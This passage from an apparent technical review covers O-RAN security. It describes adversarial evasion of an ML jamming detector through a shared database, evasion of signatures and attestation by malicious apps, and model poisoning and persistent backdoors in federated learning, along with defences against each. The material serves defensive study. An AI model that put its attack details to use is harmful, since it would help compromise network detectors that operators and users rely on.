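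*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a central arbiter that collects the requests of all xApps and makes a single decision. The arbiter never relaxes physical limits or the operator's rules, such as a minimum data rate for protected users. It meets other targets in order of priority and restricts how far settings can move in one round. In simulations with deliberately corrupted requests, it broke none of the fixed limits. A simpler method that only trimmed the requests to what was physically possible left at least one protected user below the minimum rate in 65 to 92 percent of rounds.

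The arbiter needs more computing time as the network grows. With one cell and five users, it always finished within the one-second limit. With six cells and 30 users, it missed the limit in 29 percent of rounds and used another action it had already checked. It also handles only xApps, so it would not control the power-saving application in Ko and colleagues' simulation, which is an rApp. Some implicit conflicts would also remain, because no arbiter can enforce a limit that nobody has modelled.

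*ACCoRD* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for the arbiter itself. This arbiter caused fewer harmful events than fixed rules in medium and heavy traffic. However, it keeps adjusting to the results of its own decisions, which adds another learner to the network.

Joint training lets applications adapt to each other before they go live. *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)* (2022) describes what can happen without it. One xApp assigns high power to a block of spectrum while another gives that block to a user with little traffic, which wastes the power. In Ko and colleagues' simulation, pairs that had trained together reversed 29 to 36 percent of their switch-offs, at most about half the rate of the rule-based pair. But vendors would have to coordinate their training, and the benefit may depend on keeping the same partner. When Ko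 and colleagues swapped in load balancers trained the same way from different random starting values, the share of phones with poor service exceeded the 5 percent limit in 10 of 20 new pairs.

They corrected this without retraining by adjusting the price λ that the power-saving application puts on poor service:

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \lambda_n \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{V_n - V^*}{V^*}\right)$$

V is the measured share of phones with poor service, V* is the target, and α sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.5 and a target of 5 percent, a measured share of 6 percent raises the price by about 11 percent. Adjusting the price this way brought all 20 pairs to within half a percentage point of the target. It was less reliable when the two applications had trained under different traffic loads, and in one such group only 12 of 20 pairs came that close. It was also slow, taking 18 or 19 simulated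 days, including a ten-day measuring window, to get back on target after the load changed. When the load changed every 20 days, only two of five runs were back on target after it had fallen.

An operator can also limit how often a setting may change. In the two-cell example, if cells switch instantly, B switches off 60 times an hour and A is overloaded for about a second each time, or one minute in total. If B had to stay in each state for at least five minutes, it would switch off only six times an hour, but A would be overloaded for half of that hour. If the limit applied only to switching off, the load balancer could still bring B back after a second, and A would be overloaded for only about ten seconds an hour.

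Such a limit slows the cycle but does not end it. Ko and colleagues applied a five-minute limit to every change in their simulation, so the rule-based pair reversed most of its switch-offs almost as soon as the limit allowed. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) combines a waiting period with a change to the rule. If too many phones lose service and cells keep switching on and off, an rApp lowers the load below which a cell may switch off. In the two-cell example, any threshold below 30 blocks would stop the cycle, but the operator would pay for the power that B uses.

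## An interference detector deceived through a shared database

Conflicting applications damage a network by accident, but a hostile developer could write an application that does so on purpose. It might not need to send the base station any commands if it could change the data that other applications read. Since 2023, researchers have tested this kind of attack on one kind of xApp, which detects whether a jammer (a transmitter that drowns out other signals) is active in a cell. The base station then changes its transmission settings based on the result.

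### Spectrograms and counters

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built two versions of the detector. In the spectrogram version, the base station sends the latest 10 milliseconds of raw radio signal to the near-real-time RIC. A processing service there turns the signal into a spectrogram, a picture of its strength at each frequency over time. Steady interference on one frequency shows up as a line. The service stores the spectrogram as a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale image in the RIC's shared database. The detector fetches the newest image and uses a neural network to classify it as clean or jammed.

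The counter version uses four performance counters: the ratio of signal to interference and noise, the data rate, the share of data blocks with errors, and the modulation and coding scheme. This scheme sets how many bits the phone packs into its signal and how much redundancy it adds. The detector takes 15 readings of each counter, 60 numbers in all, over roughly 7 to 15 seconds. A round trip between the base station and the detector took 56 milliseconds with counters and 546 with spectrograms. The counter version is also more realistic, because O-RAN's most common way of splitting a base station does not deliver the raw signal to the RIC.

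The phone uses a fast, fixed scheme if the detector reports a clean channel, but if it reports a jammer, the base station adapts the scheme to the conditions. Suppose the fast scheme carries 20 megabits a second and jamming ruins half of the blocks, so 10 megabits a second get through. A slower scheme that carries 14 megabits a second and loses 5 percent of the blocks would deliver 13.3, a third more.

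### A second application with write access

The detector's neural network classifies the data the detector fetches from the database, not measurements taken directly from the radio channel. Another xApp with write access to the database can therefore replace a record before the detector reads it. An engineer who then inspected the detector would find its code and model unchanged.

*Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024), a tutorial on xApp development, explains that the database is divided into namespaces and that applications can exchange data only if they use the same one. Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, describe a traffic-steering system that depends on such sharing. One xApp stores measurements, a second uses them to predict data speeds, and a third searches them for anomalies. A single false record could therefore cause errors in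 several applications.

Dayaratne and colleagues consider a malicious xApp a more plausible threat than a fake base station because it costs an attacker much less. They also cite a study by the O-RAN Alliance's security group, which found that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation. Even an application with read-only access might reveal whether a particular user's data was used to train a model, or help someone copy the model.

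### Perturbation size

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues were the first to deceive a detector of this kind through a shared database, in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023). They simulated their 5G network and tested no defence. Chiejina and colleagues then built a network with real radio equipment (a base station, a phone and a jammer) and also tested defences. They describe their work as the first system-level analysis of such attacks. Their attacker was a second xApp that could write to the database and had complete knowledge of the detector's model.

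The perturbation size ε is the most that the attacker may change any single input value:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one and δ the change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they all push the model towards the same wrong answer. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of its 16,384 pixels by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the most harmful direction moves the total by about 1.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.013, so a detector can cope well with noise and still be easy to deceive.

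These are Chiejina and colleagues' results at a perturbation size of 0.1:

| Detector's input | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack with defensive distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Counters | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

An accuracy of 0 percent is worse than guessing. The attack's stated aim was to make jammed signals look clean, but a detector that always answered "clean" would still be right whenever there was no jammer. Either the attack must also have made clean signals look jammed, or the test must have counted only jammed signals. In the live network, the damage came from jammers that the detector missed.

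That live test lasted three minutes, with the jammer on for the second half. Under attack, throughput fell and more blocks contained errors, although the paper shows this only as curves. With the distilled models, the network performed about as well as it did without an attack. The jamming signal was strong, and Chiejina and colleagues leave weaker signals for later work.

The design of the testbed probably made the damage worse. An ordinary base station continuously adjusts its modulation and coding scheme based on reports of signal quality, without an xApp. The testbed switched to a fixed scheme whenever the detector reported a clean channel, so a false report of a clean channel also turned off the protection this adjustment normally provides.

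### How distillation works

A neural network gives each possible answer a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. If "jammed" scores 4 and "clean" scores 0, the network assigns "jammed" a probability of 98 percent at T = 1 but only 60 percent at T = 10. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme but does not change the ranking of the answers.

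In defensive distillation, engineers train one network, the teacher, at a high temperature, which softens its output probabilities. They then train a second network, the student, to reproduce those probabilities as well as the correct labels. Chiejina and colleagues gave the probabilities 90 percent of the weight. Engineers usually use distillation to compress a large model into a smaller one, but for defence both networks have the same design. The student learns from the probabilities which signals are borderline, so its output should change more gradually with its input. An attacker who inspects the student then gets a weaker indication of which pixels to change.

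Chiejina and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds altered examples with correct labels to the training data. It helped the counter version somewhat and the spectrogram version very little. But they trained on alterations of size 0.02 and tested on ones up to 0.1, so the comparison favoured distillation.

### An attacker who does not know the model

Few attackers would know the detector's model in full. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, tested a malicious xApp that could read the detector's inputs and decisions and write to the database, but had no information about the model. They used 3,000 observed decisions to train copies of the detector, and the best copy agreed with the original 99.6 percent of the time. Changes that deceived a copy often deceived the original too. This attack needed a perturbation size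 only 0.09 larger to do as much damage as an attack with full knowledge of the model.

Some of these attacks failed because the control loop was too short for them to finish in time. Calculating a change for one particular spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with one copy and 4 seconds with another, but the reported figures imply that a new spectrogram arrived every half second. The faster calculation left 64.5 percent of the spectrograms unaltered, and the slower one left 87.5 percent. The detector therefore still gave some correct answers in the live network, and the damage was inconsistent.

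The attacker can avoid this delay by preparing a single pattern in advance, because adding it to each spectrogram takes almost no time. In the live test, this attack made the detector miss the interference, and throughput fell. The table shows the detector's accuracy under attacks based on the best copy, assuming every change arrives in time.

| Perturbation size | Change calculated for each spectrogram | One precomputed pattern |
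|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% |

At size 0.1, where Chiejina and colleagues' attack had reduced accuracy to zero, the precomputed pattern had almost no effect. Accuracy fell below 50 percent, the level of random guessing, only at a size between 0.3 and 0.5. But the size only limits the largest change to any pixel, and the pattern altered most pixels by much less. At size 0.5, it changed pixels by about 0.16 on average and did more damage than individually calculated changes at size 0.2, which averaged 0.19.

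The one-second loop is not reliable protection, even against individually calculated changes. The delays in Gajjar and colleagues' test came from the large neural networks they used as copies. Chiejina and colleagues' attacker used the detector's own small network and was fast enough to harm the live connection. In that test, a one-step calculation did slightly more damage than a more thorough five-step one, probably because it altered the newest record sooner.

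### Defences against the copied detector

Distillation gave little protection against this attacker. The attacker had to increase the average change by only about 0.05 to push the distilled detector's accuracy below 50 percent. Gajjar and colleagues believe this is because the copy reproduces the detector's decisions so closely. Distillation makes it harder to learn from the defended model which changes would work, but the attacker can learn this from the copy instead.

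Adversarial training worked better than distillation. The researchers altered each of 1,500 spectrograms at seven perturbation sizes from 0.02 to 0.5, and trained the detector on the 10,500 results together with the originals. The attacker then needed an average change of 0.35, about 0.16 more than against the undefended detector. Training on a wide range of sizes may explain why adversarial training beat distillation after losing to it in the earlier study. The defenders also had an advantage because they created their examples with the same type of copy that the attacker used, which real defenders would have to guess.

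Adversarial training may therefore be most useful combined with a check on the data. A change that averages a third of the full brightness range should be much easier to notice than one of a few percent. Chiejina and colleagues' altered spectrograms were visibly different even at size 0.03, but nobody looks at the spectrograms in a running network, so somebody has to build the check.

Another option is to filter the input. In *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) placed a filter in front of an xApp that divides capacity between services. The filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and discards unusual details. Without it, false measurements changed more than 95 percent of the xApp's actions. The filter reduced that share and made the remaining errors smaller. But the false measurements contained random noise, which is much easier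 to filter out than a pattern designed to deceive.

### Switching off cells at peak time

An rApp may act only every few minutes, so an attacker has more time. Gajjar and colleagues tested one that saves power by switching cells off. Each sector of its network had a coverage cell with a range of about 2 kilometres and two capacity cells, with ranges of about 300 metres, that add capacity in busy places. The rApp's model used the share of each cell's capacity in use to choose one of six actions, such as switching off both capacity cells. The researchers trained and attacked the model with 40 days of data from a real city network.

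Here the attacker wanted the rApp to take a specific wrong action. At a perturbation size of 0.5, the best precomputed pattern produced the chosen action in 69 percent of attempts and some wrong action in 90 percent. When the attacker's copy had the same design as the rApp's model, these rates were 79 and 95 percent. The pattern that did best at size 0.5 produced the chosen action in only 15 percent of attempts at size 0.1. Calculating a separate change for each of 500 samples took almost half an hour, which might be fast enough for a small area but not for thousands of cells.

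Gajjar and colleagues measured the effect on an emulated network of three coverage cells and six capacity cells, with no real radio links or customers. The attack switched off two of the capacity cells at peak time, and their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which was already serving other users. Throughput dropped suddenly, although the paper gives no percentage. A similar overload occurs when a power-saving application conflicts with a load balancer, but here nothing would prompt the rApp to switch the cells back on while its readings still showed little demand.

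An operator could limit the damage with a fixed rule that keeps capacity cells on during busy hours, whatever the model recommends. A rule based on measured load would also work, but only if the measurements came from outside the database the attacker had altered.

### What signatures and permissions miss

Operators would check an unknown application before installing it. Under O-RAN's security requirements, as Gajjar and colleagues describe them, the RIC verifies the integrity of each xApp's package, and the xApp identifies itself with a certificate signed by the operator. Access control then limits what the xApp can read and write.

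| Measure | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed package | Changes to the application after signing | Harmful code that was there before signing |
| Certificate | An unknown program posing as an approved application | An approved application that misbehaves |
| Access control | Reading or writing outside the application's permissions | Misuse of data within those permissions |

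A signature shows who vouched for the code, but not whether it is safe. An attacker could break into a supplier's systems and add harmful code before the supplier signs the package, or hide a function that stays inactive until after installation. Gajjar and colleagues compare this with phone app stores, where malicious apps reach many users despite screening. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) therefore looks at what further evidence an operator should demand before running a third-party application.

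Access control would stop the attack on the detector if only the processing service could write spectrograms. Overly broad permissions allow the attack, such as write access for an application that only needs to read. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) lists unsafe configuration changes alongside malicious applications as threats to O-RAN data. Some applications need write access, however. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of a malicious rApp whose official job is to prepare measurements for others. It could falsify them without breaking any access rule.

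Checks on running software can catch an application that changes after installation. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) notes that O-RAN's specifications still lack a concrete way to do this, and presents a prototype that takes less than 40 milliseconds. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check. Every few seconds, the RIC queries the xApp for a cryptographic fingerprint of its code in memory and compares it with that of an approved copy. The check detected injected code in every test. It would not detect an xApp that was malicious from the start, because the approved copy would contain the same harmful code.

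Alimohammadi and colleagues also built an xApp to detect false measurements. It caught about 98 percent or more of the falsified records and wrongly flagged only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the genuine ones. If 500 phones each reported once a second, even the lower rate would mean a false alarm about every 20 seconds. The test used records falsified before they reached the RIC, with values that were inflated but not designed to escape detection. Because the xApp checks records before it stores them, it would miss any changes another application later made in the database.

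The processing service could protect its records by attaching a cryptographic tag that only it can create. The detector would then reject any spectrogram that had changed since the service stored it. In Alimohammadi and colleagues' tests, calculating a fingerprint took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte, so a 16-kilobyte spectrogram would take only about a hundredth of a millisecond. Dayaratne and colleagues recommend a broader safeguard, a tamper-evident record of where data came from and who changed it.

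Such a record would also help after an attack. Groen and colleagues suggest that the RIC log the control messages each application sends, so that operators can trace harmful actions. In this attack, however, that log would point to the detector, because the detector did make the wrong decision. To find the culprit, the operator would also need a log of who wrote to the database.

### If altered data entered retraining

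The models in these experiments were fixed, so the attacks did not change them. Once the false data stopped, the spectrogram detector would have worked normally again from the next clean picture, and the counter version after 15 clean readings.

Rahman, Hossen and colleagues (2025), in *SAJD*, built a detector that does retrain itself. Like Chiejina and colleagues' counter-based detector, it takes 15 readings of four counters as input. One rApp labels stored measurements by smoothing the signal-to-noise ratio and sorting the values into two groups, with and without interference. Another starts retraining at regular intervals, or when the detector's performance drops too far. In a 12-minute test under changing conditions, its accuracy stayed high while a fixed model's fell. Rahman and colleagues write that the system may be vulnerable to data poisoning, which they leave for future work.

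An attacker who can change the detector's input might not be able to reach its training data, which the system keeps in a separate database on the slower RIC. If the attacker altered only the input, the training data would stay correct, and the detector's answers would start to disagree with the automatic labels. This disagreement could serve as a warning, but the system might respond only by retraining, and the new model could be just as easy to deceive.

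The damage could last longer if the false values also reached the training data, for example if an attacker altered the measurements before the base station sent them to both controllers. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels on a clean channel and 5 during jamming, and the attacker changes the 5s to 20s. The labelling rApp would then mark the jammed periods as free of interference. The other counters would still show low data rates and many block errors, so the retrained model would learn that these are normal on a clean channel. This would turn the evasion attack into a poisoning attack, and the detector could keep missing jammers after the attacker lost access.

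When the detector misses a jammer, the phone stays on the fast scheme, and the scheme is one of the four counters the detector reads. If most clean examples in the training data used the fast scheme, one miss would make the next more likely.

Retraining on altered data might instead make the detector harder to deceive if the labels were correct. An operator that had switched on a test jammer itself would know that a jammer had been active, so it could label the altered measurements correctly and use them for adversarial training. It could also use some of these recordings to check each new model, as with the flows from its own test phones.

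## False updates in federated learning: an intrusion detector trained across edge devices

An attacker needed write access to a database to deceive the interference detector. In federated learning, every participant can change the shared model through the updates it sends. An attacker who controls a participating device can send an update that no honest training would produce, an attack researchers call model poisoning.

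An intrusion detector is an obvious target for false updates. Vehicles, cameras and home routers could train a shared model to recognise a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a system with traffic. These machines often belong to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under one controller. If some of them also help to train the detector, the controller can try to make it miss the attacks.

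### One round of federated averaging

In each round, the devices train copies of the server's current model θ on their own recent traffic and send back the changes, Δ. The server adds the weighted average of these changes to the model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\Delta_k$$

Here n is the number of devices, and the weights w add up to 1. The server can weight all devices equally or in proportion to their training data. With proportional weights, a device with 500 of 5,000 examples gets a weight of 0.1. A dishonest device could raise its weight by claiming more examples than it has.

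With equal weights, each device moves the model by 1/n of the update it sends. The formula doesn't limit the size of an update, so one device can outweigh all the others.

### Choosing participants by their traffic

*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that monitors the traffic each device receives instead of examining the updates it sends. It relies on the fact that a botnet has to send traffic to a device to take it over and control it. A small recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, reads ten consecutive traffic records and estimates the probability that an attack comes next. The system treats this as the probability that the device will send a poisoned model in the next round.

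It excludes any device with a probability of 0.75 or more. A reinforcement learning policy chooses the participants from the remaining devices. Its reward is higher when the model's error is low and the round is short, so the policy may also leave out an honest device with a slow processor or a poor radio link. The participants therefore change from round to round, which makes it harder for an attacker to keep a hijacked device in the training.

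Predicting attacks from traffic proved difficult. One network that Kianpisheh and colleagues tried was 88 percent accurate but missed 88 percent of the attacks. The error rates imply that only about 7 percent of the test events were attacks, so a network could miss most of them and still classify most events correctly. The researchers instead chose a network that was 77 percent accurate, missed 27 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the harmless events.

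In the simulation used to test the whole system, ten devices travelled in vehicles around a grid of streets 400 metres across, and two base stations combined the devices' updates. The network traffic came from public recordings of flooding attacks and of a botnet. In each run, the attacker took over two to four devices. These devices sent models very different from the shared one in a crude attack, or models within the normal spread of the honest devices' models in a subtle attack.

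| Situation | Accuracy of the flood detector |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92% after five rounds |
| Crude attack, no defence | 5% after five rounds |
| Crude attack, two devices excluded at random | up to 57% |
| Crude attack, devices excluded by their traffic | up to 88% |
| Subtle attack, no defence | close to the result without an attack |
| Subtle attack, devices excluded by their traffic | up to 86% |

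The defence worked very well against the crude attack. It made the detector slightly worse under the subtle one, because it excluded honest devices when there was little damage to prevent. But five rounds may be too few for a subtle attack to have much effect.

The system kept out 92 to 96 percent of the poisoned models in the crude attack and 87 to 94 percent in the subtle one, although its predictor caught only 73 percent of attacks. Kianpisheh and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the policy may have learned to leave out devices with probabilities below 0.75 as well. The claimed time saving of 1.6 milliseconds, from a process that took about 1.94, is harder to accept because the slowest processor in the simulation was only about a fifth slower than the fastest.

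False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real network, where hijacked devices are probably rarer. If three of ten devices are hijacked, a predictor with these error rates flags about two of them and two honest devices. If one device in a hundred is hijacked, it flags about 24 honest devices and may still miss the hijacked one. The predictor could also miss a device whose owner is the attacker, or one that received malicious code in a software update, because neither attack needs suspicious traffic from outside. Kianpisheh and colleagues tested only a botnet and left other attacks for later work.

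### One false value among five

Most defences examine the updates themselves. Suppose four honest devices and one attacker each send an update for a single parameter. The honest devices send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the attacker sends −10. The mean is −1.2, so the one false update is enough to move the parameter in the wrong direction.

The server could almost eliminate the damage by using either the median or a trimmed mean. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping −10 and 1.1 leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.967.

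If the attacker sends 0.8 instead, the trimmed mean is again 0.967. The trimmed mean would have been 1.0 if the fifth device had been honest and sent 1.0. The attacker has therefore lowered the result by 0.033 with a value that an honest device might send on an unusual day, so the server has no good reason to exclude it.

A shift of 0.033 hardly matters in one round, but the attacker can repeat it. If nothing corrects the parameter, 30 rounds add up to a shift of 1.0, as much as the honest devices contribute in a whole round. Usually the honest devices do correct it. Suppose their updates close a tenth of the gap between the parameter and the value that best fits their data. Then the error caused by the attack develops as

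$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 0.033$$

and levels off at 0.33, where the honest correction balances the attack. That is ten times the shift from a single round. For a parameter that matters only for rare traffic, honest devices have little data to pull it back. If they close only a hundredth of the gap each round, the error grows to 3.3.

If 100 pushes went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move a parameter only about as far as ten pushes in the same direction. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites work in which malicious devices evaded advanced defences by staying consistent over many rounds. It also mentions devices that reconnect with a new strategy. A server that judges each round separately can miss both, so the server needs a record of each device's behaviour over time.

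### How many attackers, and how similar the honest devices

Rules such as the median are known as robust aggregation. Each works only under certain conditions:

| Rule | What the server does | Limit on attackers | What honest updates must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | Fewer than half of the devices | Close together around the middle |
| Trimmed mean | Drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest | No more than the number dropped at each end | Similar enough that trimming loses little |
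| Krum, a distance-based rule | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours | For f attackers, more than 2f + 2 devices in total | One compact cluster |

The limit on attackers can be hard to respect because the operator does not know how many there are. If a second attacker in the example replaced the 0.9 with another −10, trimming one value at each end would leave −10, 1.0 and 1.0, which average −2.67. Trimming two at each end would fix this but leave only the middle value.

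Radio conditions can also change the share of attackers from one round to the next. Suppose four of ten devices are hijacked, which is within the median's limit. If three honest devices lose their connection in a tunnel, the attackers are four of the remaining seven and can set the median. Excluding honest devices because of false alarms has the same effect.

The similarity condition matters because an attacker can shift the result further without standing out when honest updates vary more. If the four honest devices sent 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, a low fifth value would reduce the trimmed mean from 1.0 to 0.833, five times the earlier shift. The median can move too. With honest updates of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, a low fifth value reduces it from 1.0 to 0.8.

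Mobile devices are likely to produce this kind of spread. A device at the edge of a cell has more delays and retransmissions than one beside the mast, so their harmless traffic differs, and so do the models they train. *GuardFed* (2025) notes that such natural differences can hide small malicious changes. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, make the same point about servers that have no access to the local data. Kianpisheh and colleagues did not test this difficulty in their simulation, because they distributed the training data among the devices at random.

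Noise on the radio link can make false updates harder to filter out. In *FedSharp*, Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 devices in a ring, 33 of them malicious, that passed models to one another without a server. Each model keeps some of the noise from earlier transmissions, so noise builds up as models travel around the ring. Averaging more models reduces the noise but may include more malicious ones. One type of attacker can look better than the honest devices because it sends the average of the honest models with a large change to a single parameter, and this average contains less noise than any individual model.

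Their method first rejects models in which one parameter stands out, then averages the 33 that do best on the device's own data. It recognised 93.5 to 94.9 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 29.4 to 38.1 percent for a method that picked a single model. On a harder set of photographs, the new method's accuracy was only 32.8 to 48.8 percent. The simulation added noise directly to the model's parameters, as an analogue transmission would. Ordinary mobile data links are digital and correct most such errors, so noise would be a smaller problem on those links.

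### Poison that changes how an update compresses

Robust rules can do worse than the plain mean even when honest devices hold similar data. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compared several rules with 9 of 25 devices malicious. The table shows the final accuracy on photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10 percent.

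| Rule | Attack within the normal spread | Attack in the opposite direction | Attack designed to evade distance checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% |
| Median | 34.8% | 14.0% | 10.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5% | 10.0% | 22.0% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 48.0% | 17.7% |
| DnC | 57.3% | 51.3% | 58.8% |
| CRAFT | 58.8% | 54.1% | 57.8% |

The first attack comes from the same earlier paper as the subtle attack on the flood detector, and plain averaging withstood it fairly well in both studies. The median failed under the other two attacks although only 36 percent of the devices were malicious, well below its theoretical limit of half, so an operator can't choose a rule by its limit alone. DnC, which removes updates that stand out along suspicious directions, did well throughout, but someone has to specify the expected number of attackers.

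CRAFT, Shome and Eiers' own method, does not need that number. Devices often compress their updates to save radio capacity, which loses some detail. The server decompresses the updates, puts them on a common scale, then compresses and decompresses them again. It records five statistics for each update, including how much the values changed, how much smaller the data became and how many values ended up near zero. Updates from honest training tend to respond to compression in similar ways, while an artificial update may respond differently even if its values look normal.

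The server finds the smallest region that contains the statistics of more than half of the devices, and gives each device a trust weight according to its distance d from the centre:

$$a = \frac{1}{1+(2d)^4}$$

The weight is 0.5 at half the region's radius (d = 0.5), about 0.06 at the edge, and 0.004 at twice the radius. The server then takes a median in which more trusted devices count for more.

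CRAFT was the most accurate method in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest. For the photographs, the server took 1.35 seconds to process a round instead of 0.40, and for the two larger models it took more than 3 seconds. When the devices had less similar data, the attackers' combined weight rose in one test from 0.28 to 1.21 percent, still far below the 36 percent a plain mean would have given them. But Shome and Eiers designed the method for devices with similar data and did not test it against backdoors.

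### Hiding updates and inspecting them

All of these rules require the server to see individual updates, which can reveal private data. Sen and Dasgupta cite attacks that reconstructed training images and text from such updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) explains that secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each update behind random masks that cancel out in the sum. If one device adds 37 to its update and another subtracts 37, the server can't read either value, but their total is still correct.

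In the five-device example, the server would receive only the sum of the updates, −6. That total would show that something was wrong, but not which device was responsible. If the attacker sent 0.8, the total would be 4.8 and nothing would look wrong. The server could not calculate the median or the trimmed mean from either total.

*Giskard* (2026) describes this conflict as fundamental. It cites proofs that there are limits to how much privacy, robustness and accuracy a system can combine if each device adds noise to its own update. Anonymity adds another difficulty because it prevents the server from linking a device's updates from different rounds. *RAIN* (2026) notes that earlier defences stop working when a system both adds noise and removes identities.

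*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites two partial solutions. One borrows from group testing in medicine. The server sees only the sums of updates from overlapping groups of devices, and a device that belongs to every suspicious group is probably the attacker. This could find the device that sent −10 but is unlikely to find the one that sent 0.8. The other method computes the similarity of updates while they are still encrypted.

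A different approach limits what each device can contribute. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) describes a secure majority vote at each edge server. Devices vote only on whether a parameter should go up or down, so an update of −10 counts the same as any other downward update. *EdgeDetect* (2026) describes an intrusion detector for 6G devices that also reduces every value to +1 or −1 and encrypts the updates. The detector's accuracy was 98 percent in normal conditions and 87 percent when 5 percent of the contributions were poisoned and the data were severely unbalanced. When values are encrypted, the server can rely on the limit only if each device proves that it sent +1 or −1.

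Kianpisheh and colleagues' defence avoids the conflict because the server never has to read an update. However, someone has to monitor every device's traffic, which is also private.

### The energy cost of defences

Checking hidden updates can require a lot of communication. *PRoVeFL* (2026) measured it for 200 devices, two servers and a model with 100,000 parameters. Krum needed 26.18 gigabytes, the trimmed mean 5.92, and a simple check on the size of each update only 0.005. The simple check would catch −10 and miss 0.8, so the method that needs the least communication works only against the crudest attack. Krum needs so much because it compares every pair of updates, and the number of pairs grows from 45 for ten devices to 19,900 for 200. *TinyGuard* (2026) compares short statistical summaries instead, so its workload grows only in proportion to the number of devices, and its accuracy was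 within 3 to 4 percent of the more demanding methods.

Hiding the updates also takes computing time and bandwidth. In *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025), a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, took about 432 milliseconds to encrypt and mask one device's update, and had to send about 12 times as much data. The update contained only 8,192 values, while many neural networks have millions.

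In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much electricity a defence against poisoned data uses. The defence divides the training data into partitions, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote, so a poisoned example can corrupt only one model. Using 500 partitions instead of 15 increased electricity use by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10 percent. It also reduced accuracy from more than 80 percent to about 50 percent, because each model had so little data to learn from.

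With 15 partitions, the attack caused its intended errors in less than 1 percent of cases when at most 15 percent of the data were poisoned, and in 28 percent of cases when 40 percent were poisoned. Losada and colleagues ran these tests on desktop computers with ordinary photographs, not in a cellular network. They compared two settings of the defence, so the 200 watt-hours are not the energy it adds to unprotected training.

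The timing of a defence also affects how much energy small devices waste. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* that training on a device can take more energy than sending the result. If the server rejects an update after it arrives, the device has already spent that energy. Choosing the participants before the round, as in the flood detector, avoids this waste. Running a detector also uses energy. EdgeDetect needed 12 millijoules for each decision on a Raspberry Pi 4, so a device that checked 100 traffic flows a second would draw 1.2 watts, enough to drain a 15-watt-hour phone battery in about half a day.

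### Backdoors that outlast the attack

A flood detector with a backdoor might miss only the floods that have a particular feature. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of backdoor in a video surveillance system that four organisations, one of them malicious, trained together. The trigger was poor lighting, which occurs naturally, so the attacker could use the backdoor without altering any video.

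With plain averaging, the less noticeable of two attacks reduced normal accuracy by less than 2 percent on average, which is within the usual variation between rounds. At the attack's peak, the model missed 56.7 percent of the incidents filmed in poor light. After the attack ended, the model continued to miss more than 25 percent of them for an average of 336 more rounds. The more intensive attack had a stronger effect at first, but it reduced normal accuracy by 7.5 percent and faded sooner. An operator that watches only overall accuracy would therefore be more likely to catch the shorter-lived backdoor.

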